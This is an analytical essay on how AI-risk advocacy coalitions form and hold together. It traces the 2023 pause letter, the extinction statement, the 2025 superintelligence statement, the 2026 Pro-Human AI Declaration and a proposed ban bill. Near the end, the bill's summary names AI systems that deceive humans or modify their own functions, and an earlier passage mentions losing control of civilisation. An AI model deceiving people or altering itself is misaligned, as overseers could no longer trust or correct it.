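# How Advocacy Coalitions Keep Their Integrity When Broad Statements Attract Actors with Opposing Aims

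## What is a broad coalition statement, and why do people with opposing aims sign one?

A broad coalition statement is a short public text whose signers agree on its demand but not on their wider aims. A trade unionist may sign a call to slow down a technology to protect jobs, while a libertarian may sign it to keep power out of a few hands, and neither has to accept the other's politics. Campaigners on the risks of artificial intelligence have published several such texts since 2023. One is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a call to prohibit, until certain conditions are met, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the statement's backers as a bipartisan coalition.

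Signing such a text creates few obligations. Members of a standing coalition commit to more, because they keep acting together after publication, under one name, with spokespeople and usually some shared money. The unions, faith groups and conservative media figures who announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026 are closer to a standing coalition than to a list of names. The declaration contains 34 principles, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. An incubated organisation starts with another organisation's staff or money, and its founders intend it to become independent later. Humans First, a campaign group on AI, is an example. A front group presents itself as independent while a concealed sponsor founds, funds or directs it. The nearest AI case is the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a child-safety campaign with hidden funding. Concealment distinguishes a front group from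 an incubated organisation, since many respectable groups started with someone else's money and disclosed it.

A coalition's integrity has three parts that an outsider can check. The first is its aim, or whether it still asks for what its members agreed to, which anyone can check by comparing the signed text with later press releases and lobbying. The second is its voice, or who speaks in its name and whether the members gave them that right. The third is truthfulness about members and money, or whether the people listed really signed and whether the coalition discloses who funds it. A coalition can be open about its donors and still drift from its aim, so passing one check is little evidence that it will pass the others. Capture happens when one partner or an outsider uses the coalition's name to promote something the other members never agreed to. It is a failure of aim, and its most likely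 cause is a failure of voice.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Lawyers faced the question of how opponents can agree on a common text long before AI campaigners did. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people settle a legal dispute while disagreeing about fundamental principle. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, and leave the larger theory unsettled. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Suppose two judges think a city may not ban a certain march, one because free speech is a natural right and the other because governments that ban marches end up governing badly. They can strike down the ban without settling the philosophy. Sunstein regards this as good because it promotes social stability and lets people who differ deeply show each other respect.

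In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguished agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract wording, such as "freedom of speech" or "equality under the law". Judges can decide a case together without agreeing on the theory behind it. People who would disagree about almost any actual case can also write an abstract phrase into a constitution together. Both kinds of agreement appear in statements on AI, and they work very differently after the signing.

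Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They described two camps of researchers, one worried about the harms of existing systems and the other about far more capable future systems. They argued that both camps could support the same norms of caution about publishing research that others might misuse. The first would do so because it fears new tools for crime and disinformation, and the second because it fears where the open development of advanced AI might lead.

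In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch offers a less comfortable explanation of how large alliances form. Between 2008 and 2018, Critch talked informally with about thirty people, mostly academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". Critch recalls asking each of them whether they were conscious, how they could tell, and then, over one to three hours, what the thing they had found was like. The answers fell into seventeen categories. Some people meant the mind's ability to examine its own thoughts, others meant pleasure and pain, and a couple meant being awake. When Critch told them what the others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised.

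Yet nearly all of them would agree that conscious beings matter morally. Critch calls this kind of alliance conflationary because its members rally to the same word but understand it differently. The confusion helps the alliance grow, since a word with more meanings can attract more people. Members also resist clarifying the word, whether by design or by habit, because a precise definition would split them into factions. Critch suggests that "fairness", "justice", "alignment" and "safety" may work the same way in debates about AI.

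The interviews are weak evidence about consciousness, as Critch admits, because he took few notes, had no second observer, and reconstructed the answers from memory. One reader who reviewed the post voted against it for its misleading method but still found the concept valuable. That assessment seems about right. The interviews give a vivid example of the mechanism and show that it is possible, but they can't show how common it is in politics.

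Unlike Sunstein's judges, Critch's interviewees didn't know that they disagreed. This difference suggests a rough test for any coalition, which is to tell each signer what the others want and why, and see who leaves. An incompletely theorized agreement should survive this test because nobody in it assumed that the reasons were shared, but a conflationary alliance should lose members.

Stix and Maas warn that an agreement that skips the underlying dispute, even knowingly, may collapse suddenly when a new question comes up, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They are most concerned about loosely worded texts. A regulator can act on a certification scheme with named safety tests, but not on a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development. People who sign such a statement may feel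 that they have already agreed and stop debating their differences. Stix and Maas recommend keeping agreements close to concrete policies.

People refuse to sign statements because of the concrete policies in them. Each detail gives some possible signer a reason to refuse, but removing it also removes something the signers could have told a government or a company to do. Two statements from 2023 were almost an experiment in this trade-off, because they appeared ten weeks apart and some of the same people had to decide whether to sign each one.

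### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, came just after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model. The letter called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. It also called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

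So the demand had an actor, an act and a length of time, roughly as Stix and Maas recommend, but its scope was unclear. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI answered only after publication, saying that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

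The letter's reasons were much less specific than its demand. FLI asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. A scholar of disinformation could find one familiar worry in that list and someone who feared human extinction could find another, but each had to sign a letter that contained all four.

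Few signers had a say in the letter's wording. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. FLI added that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely and that this was fine. It also said that the FAQs expressed its own views and not necessarily those of the signers, which was good practice because they had signed only the letter.

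### What the early signers thought

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec investigated why people had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT, asking for a half-hour conversation and offering a written form to those without the time. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Their sample ranged from retired academics to company heads, across five continents.

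Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Several did not agree with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this, so you weigh it up.

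These signatories all thought that AI development was moving too fast, and most wanted to get the attention of a particular group. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference where a thousand signatures would not. Others wanted the public's attention. Baeza-Yates signed partly because the prominent names already on the list meant that the letter would make news. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, was content with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

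Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority of their contributors did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the [letter] warn about". Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. Several worried about misinformation, and others mentioned fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, the treatment of low-paid workers who label data and moderate content, and the concentration of power in a few companies. A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

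Their proposed remedies differed as much as their worries. No one in the sample would leave AI entirely to the free market. But Koppel wanted no one to build anything stronger than GPT-4, while Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work and asked instead for the power to inspect training data and methods. Both men signed a demand for a six-month halt. A legislator who took the list of signatories as a mandate could have learned little more from it than that these people wanted some significant regulation.

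Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. People with reservations may also have been more likely to answer a student's email about a controversial letter than people who fully agreed with it. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public mockery of the letter's talk of doom, so signers had a motive to play down any such fears of their own. We can't use the survey to estimate what share of all signers believed in the danger of extinction, but it does show that a signature was poor evidence of that belief, even among experts who signed early.

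It also fits neither theory very well. These signers could identify the lines on which they disagreed with FLI, so they weren't confused about a word, as Critch's account requires. Sunstein's judges agree on an outcome for different reasons, but some of these signers rejected the outcome. They agreed that publishing the letter would do some good. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, seems to have held a similar view. Six months later, he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a similar guess within days of the letter's publication, calling it "probably" a conversation starter, as Fortune (2023) reported.

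### False names, unwilling sources and Elon Musk

The letter's first problem was fake signatures. Before the press embargo lifted, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were listed at the top, though neither had signed. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told Brandon Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule was listed near the top. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the list. FLI stopped displaying new names while its checks caught up.

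The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media too early and that people had "maliciously" added others' names. That is plausible, and nothing suggests that FLI wanted the false names, but its form let strangers sign for the head of the company the letter most concerned. FLI now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each signature. It marks a name as verified only after direct contact with the person or a public declaration from them. Its page for the pause letter lists 31,810 signatures, whereas Struckman and Kupiec, writing within two months of publication, put the figure above 50,000. Names that never passed vetting may explain the gap.

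A different complaint came from experts whom the letter cited but who had not signed it or been claimed as signers. FLI's letter cited twelve pieces of research, and Reuters found four experts among the cited authors who were unhappy to be included. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued in her paper that present-day AI could already worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Mitchell, whose paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a well-known critique of large language models, said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters. Tegmark answered that a citation claims an author's support for only one sentence. He was right by academic convention, but newspaper readers don't follow that convention, and because the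 letter depended on famous names, they could be expected to take the cited experts for supporters too.

In their joint response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that AI is already causing harm, that this harm results from the acts of people and companies, and that regulators should pursue transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. They also thought it was time to act, as Fox Business noted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They accepted some of FLI's recommendations but objected to the attention to "imaginary" digital minds.

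This is a problem for the hope that people can agree on measures without agreeing on the reasons for them. FLI had stated its reasons before its measures, and these critics thought the reasons themselves did harm by drawing attention away from companies' conduct and towards hypothetical machines. Vardi disliked the same passages but signed anyway, while Gebru and her co-authors would not have signed, apparently because they and Vardi expected the publicity to have different effects.

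Another signatory, Elon Musk, had registered an AI company on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, with himself as sole director, according to a Nevada filing described in Fox Business's *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The documents surfaced only in April. By then, Musk had also bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. People who signed in March had no public way of knowing that he was preparing to compete with the AI developers they were asking to stop.

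Critics had suspected a commercial motive even before this came out. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 would stop OpenAI from advancing while leaving its rivals, some of which employed signers, free to catch up. On this reading, the letter fits a pattern the economist Bruce Yandle called Bootleggers and Baptists, in which one group backs a rule on moral grounds and another because it profits. Tegmark called the charge "hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. When discussing other countries, FLI also maintained that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

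The filing doesn't show what Musk wanted. If he planned to compete with OpenAI, he would gain from a pause, but he could also have signed because he thought the race was dangerous, even if he meant to join it anyway. He had warned about AI for years. Fortune reported that June that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause, which counts a little against the idea that he signed as a scheme to catch up. Nobody paused, so the call for a pause didn't help anyone catch up.

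The clearer damage was that the press identified the letter with Musk. Reuters put "Musk-backed campaign" in its headline, and the magazine PC Gamer ran *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The label had some basis, since the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI (Reuters at first wrote "primary" and had to correct it). But it made a text written by FLI's staff and signed by a great many scientists look like one rich man's project. A rule about who may speak for a coalition would not have prevented this, because Musk did not have to say anything for it to happen.

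### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and comparing that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or any other policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had been one of the researchers cited in the pause letter and had stood by that letter. He deliberately kept the new statement short. He told David Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that longer statements can bury their main message and that "people might object to small details".

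Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals who had signed the sentence by the first day. They included the heads of the companies, among them Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed, as did people from well outside the industry, such as the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Neither Musk nor anyone from Meta was on the list at its release.

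The signature totals make a poor comparison, since FLI invited the whole public to sign its letter and ended with tens of thousands of names. The people who refused to sign the pause letter but signed the extinction statement are more informative. Altman had criticized the letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause. He then signed the statement, a single sentence with no technical detail, which Meyer drily observed had at least dropped the contentious pause. Fortune reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google, thought a pause made no sense because the research would continue in China. He could sign the extinction statement without giving up that view. His case is less clear than Altman's, because he had also been holding back from criticizing companies while he worked for Google. Still, because the statement didn't call for a pause, neither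 man's stated objection to the letter applied to it.

Meyer thought the extinction statement's vagueness suited the companies in particular, because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. The second point holds even if Altman and Amodei sincerely believed what they signed. FLI had demanded a pause, so anyone could check whether the labs had complied. By September 2023 they had not, and Tegmark told The Guardian that executives felt trapped in a "race to the bottom". The extinction statement required no action that anyone could check. A company could sign it in May and train a larger model in June without contradicting it. The statement also proposed no policy for governments to adopt, which is more or less what Hendrycks intended. He hoped it would inspire further thought about policies to reduce the risk.

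The shorter statement also failed to win over the pause letter's critics on the other side. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", responded that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The center had cut the part of the message that company heads disliked but kept what Bender objected to.

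## How was the left–right AI coalition of 2025 and 2026 put together?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which wrote the 2023 pause letter, spent about a year building the coalition. It published a one-sentence demand in October 2025, gathered unions, churches and campaigners to agree on a longer declaration in early 2026, and brought several backers together on one stage in Washington in September 2026.

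### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reported it the same day. (FLI's website now dates the press release 27 March 2026, probably because it republished the page.) The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The demand is 30 words long, eight more than the extinction statement.

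Unlike the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement asks for something, a prohibition, but it doesn't say who should impose it, how many scientists make a consensus, or who would measure public buy-in. These gaps left room for signers who wanted quite different things, as the comments they supplied for the press release show. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio on what researchers must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, says the proposal is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and completely unnecessary.

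Bengio and Moore can both sign today because neither condition for lifting the prohibition is close to being met. If scientists reached a consensus and the public came to agree, Bengio would have little reason to keep the prohibition, but Moore would still object on moral grounds. They can sign now and put off that disagreement, much as Sunstein's judges leave their philosophy out of a ruling.

The signers were a broader group than any FLI had assembled in 2023. They included Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed alongside Steve Bannon, a podcaster and former chief strategist to Donald Trump, and Glenn Beck, another conservative broadcaster. O'Brien described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's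 movement while his White House was working to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, also wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, though he didn't expect them to sign. He told O'Brien that he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in. Company heads had been the most valued signatories of the extinction statement, but Tegmark didn't need them for this one because he was trying to turn other people against what they were doing.

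The list began with several hundred names. By the end of the month it had more than 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

Alongside the statement, FLI also published a national poll in which 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (which discloses that FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher) shows that this figure combines the 30% who said that superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it was safe. The public majority was therefore split almost evenly over the same question that divided the signers. Tegmark went further than the poll when he said that "95% of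 Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll, 5% supported unregulated development, but people who want regulation may still want their country to get there first.

### From Manhattan to New Orleans

Signing a one-sentence statement doesn't give people much to do together. FLI's next project was a longer text, and this time it wanted the future signers to help write it. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a Verge article based on interviews with participants, gives the fullest account of how they did so.

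The work began with private conversations. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her side had talked at length with Tegmark over several months. She found FLI's outlook similar to her union's guidelines for AI in schools, and she helped draft the declaration although she couldn't attend the main meeting. FLI also held a trial meeting in Manhattan to see whether people from opposing camps could work together. Tegmark invited Joe Allen to that meeting and to the larger one that followed in New Orleans. Allen was then, or had previously been, a correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, and he later became a fellow at the campaign group Humans First.

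About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel there. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who attended. Hiding the guest list probably raised attendance, since nobody could refuse because of another guest or be pressured by their own side to stay away. But it also prevented unions and churches from asking their members beforehand whether they objected to the other guests. Guests could see whom they were joining once they arrived, whereas the signers of the pause letter could not when FLI first sent it to them.

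The meeting almost certainly took place in late January 2026. The organisers' event page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the dates as 26–28 January and lists a check-in time and an evening reception. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but an agenda for guests who have to book travel is better evidence than a reporter's summary some weeks later. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) also gives early January, but it is only the opening of Nguyen's article, reposted by one of the declaration's signatories.

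The same page has about a hundred biographies, including those of the staff who ran the event, and they show how deliberately FLI had recruited. At least a dozen of the people listed worked for FLI, among them a moral theologian who was its liaison to American faith groups and an organiser responsible for labour outreach. The guests came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the conservative Heritage Foundation, *War Room*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Others came from several AI risk organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US.

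FLI left out the AI industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had produced 23 principles for AI research, endorsed by Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, among others. All three now run or own companies competing to build the most powerful systems. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that excluding industry this time was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events she had seen corporate interests come to dominate the discussion because of their size and funding. Nguyen reports that no one from the industry was invited, but the event page lists the chief executives of two small AI companies, Conjecture and Servitium AI, so in practice FLI excluded the large developers. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, also advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

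To Allen's surprise, the participants then quickly agreed that companies should not exploit children's emotional attachments for profit and that AI should not have legal personhood. Even the least popular position in the declaration won the approval of 94% of the 90 people attending, so about five objected. That is a striking result for a group that included Heritage and the Progressive Democrats of America, but FLI had chosen people who were already unhappy with the technology companies, and the figure covers only positions that reached the declaration. Nobody has published how the participants voted on ideas that failed.

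### What the declaration's signers agreed to

FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that it was written over several workshops and finished after the New Orleans meeting. The text has five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting the human experience, human liberty, and company accountability. Hardin counts 33 principles. The draft on the event page has 34 entries because it prints the "Capability Honesty" principle twice.

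Some of the declaration's principles are specific enough for a legislature to use. One would require chatbots to be tested before release for harms such as an increase in users' suicidal thoughts, and another would create criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI that causes catastrophic harm. Other principles are closer to the loose wording that Stix and Maas warned about. For example, even the companies that the declaration criticises could agree that AI development should "prioritize solving real problems".

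The draft declaration also repeats the October statement's demand, with one small change. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it *can* be done safely, whereas the statement required agreement that it *will* be. A scientist might believe that a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely but that the existing companies would not. That scientist could support lifting the prohibition under the declaration's wording but not under the statement's. Probably few signers noticed the change, and nothing suggests that FLI meant to weaken the demand.

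A possible signer can find many more reasons to refuse thirty-three principles than one sentence, so the drafters asked signatories for less. According to the draft, the signatories agree with "the spirit of" the principles, and FLI labels the preamble as its own work. The preamble contains the more contentious language, such as a warning about an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In 2023, by contrast, anyone who signed the call for a pause also had to endorse FLI's reasons for it.

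At least one organisation used the latitude to qualify its endorsement. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on giving people control of their data, strongly supported the declaration's "animating vision" but said that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they became policy. Its note is printed with the list of endorsers in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). The qualification was sensible, and those who signed without a note did not necessarily have fewer reservations.

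More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, an NBC News report. They included the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed again as individuals, and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, joined them. Explaining the appeal to Nguyen, Weingarten said her union could push for child safety alone, but legislators would be more nervous if the same demand came from several unions, religious groups and people on the other side of politics. She called the principles a start and said that the people had to force the government to act if it would not.

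People from the ACLU and the Heritage Foundation attended the New Orleans meeting, but neither organisation is listed among the endorsers on the declaration's website. They may have had objections, or rules against signing other people's texts. In either case, attending the meeting is weaker evidence of support than signing the declaration.

One name on the declaration was also wrong at first. FLI told The Verge that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, had signed, but the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. Nguyen's article now carries FLI's correction. The distinction has some practical importance because the federation evidently signs AI letters in its own name when it wants to. When unions and other groups wrote to Congress about AI in a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute signed on separate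 lines, with FLI further down the same list. The mistake looks like carelessness, but it made the coalition's most important union endorsement seem weightier than it was.

The total number of organisations on the longer list of endorsers is a poor guide to the coalition's strength. The list has grown to more than 200 entries, including organisations listed twice, several very small businesses, and one entry called "Self". These problems don't cast doubt on the large unions and churches near the top.

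FLI polled the public on the principles after the New Orleans meeting and before publishing them. With the firm Tavern Research, it surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February, and weighted the sample so that Trump and Harris voters had roughly equal shares. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. When respondents chose between two visions of AI, 80% preferred the one with humans in charge, children protected, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, and 10% preferred the one with fast progress and few heavy rules. The first vision had the support of 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters. Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed with the proposal to prohibit superintelligence until it was safe and had public support, while 9% disagreed.

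Javorsky saw the poll as a check on whether the people in the room were representative. It supports her on one point, since Republicans and Democrats leaned the same way on every question. But the first vision combined several attractive things and mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower medical progress or losing ground to China. The poll also doesn't show how many of these voters would change their vote over AI. FLI was trying to raise that number, and had begun to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, it could not campaign for candidates.

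### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The coalition's most public moment was the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference FLI organised in Washington on 15 September 2026. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists the speakers, who included Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. San Francisco's Catholic archbishop also spoke, as did Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears.

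Coalition members brought their own priorities. Weingarten hoped that Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and that this promise would help them in the November elections. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, had signed the declaration and wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She warned against accepting a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety, a trade that some of her allies might be willing to make.

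Sanders and Bannon shared a stage, and both attacked the power of the technology companies. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) summarizes their shared position as a belief that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. In language much like Sanders's, Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon disagreed over China. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. He also asked the heads of AI companies to stop funding political committees that attack candidates who favour strict rules. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at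 home. He wanted to stop China from getting any American chips, whether legally or on the black market.

Sanders needs Beijing's cooperation, and Bannon's quarantine would make it harder to get. Yet neither man was departing from the declaration, because its draft principles don't mention China, treaties or exports. The drafters left China out because their signers could not agree on it, or perhaps it never came up. The omission worked well enough for a statement of principles, but anyone who tries to turn those principles into national policy will have to take a position on China.

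### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The declaration's backers are easy to confuse with the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate organisation with a similar name. Signing the declaration doesn't make anyone a member of the coalition, which has a chief executive, a steering committee and more than 50 member organisations on four continents, including the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, and the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The coalition coordinates policy work and messaging, and plans to help design AI systems and to work with countries other than the United States and China.

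It has five co-founders: Tomicah Tillemann, its chief executive; Lara Galinsky, its executive director; Frank McCourt, the businessman who founded Project Liberty; Anthony Aguirre of FLI; and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. Three of the five have ties to Project Liberty, since Tillemann signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute and Galinsky went to New Orleans as Project Liberty's head of partnerships. Project Liberty, FLI and Ergo Impact also sit on the steering committee, along with the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network and the Canadian AI institute Mila.

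The coalition's funding is less clear, because its description of how it works doesn't identify its funders. Project Liberty and Omidyar Network both have wealthy founders and could easily afford to support it, but their seats on the steering committee don't prove that they donate. The coalition's founders list their names and affiliations on its website, so it does not resemble a front group with a concealed sponsor. An outsider applying the third check of integrity, truthfulness about members and money, could confirm who the members are but would still have to ask who funds the coalition.

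### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

When Sanders spoke in Washington, he had already announced a bill on the coalition's central subject, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He and Casar announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd, eight days after the assembly. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. A petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493.

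The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced AI systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* adds that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". The ban also covers systems with what the bill calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions.

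The bill's ban goes well beyond the statement that 65,000 people had signed. It would not end once the statement's two conditions were met, and it covers more systems. FLI had defined superintelligence as AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI about as capable as a person. If he was right, the ban might apply to a product already on sale.

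The bill is a fair test of how strongly the declaration's shared wording binds its signatories, and so far it has not bound them very strongly. The clearest response came from Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had signed the declaration both personally and through his organisation. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". This broke no promise, because he had endorsed the spirit of a conditional prohibition and the bill contained a permanent one.

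Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also signed the declaration, came closer to supporting the bill. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports him as arguing that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence might come too late. By this second-hand account, he defended the bill's definition, which falls short of endorsing the bill. FLI hosted Sanders as a speaker the week before he unveiled the bill, but that is not an endorsement either. Bannon's demands at the assembly conflict with the bill, because he wanted to deal with China before regulating at home, while the bill would begin with a domestic pause. The two still overlap somewhat, as the bill lists export controls among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad.

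Some of the most explicit support came from inside the industry that FLI had kept out of New Orleans. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke only for himself. It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors' plans for the bill may also make it harder for conservative signers to support. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives in Congress see the ban as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates.

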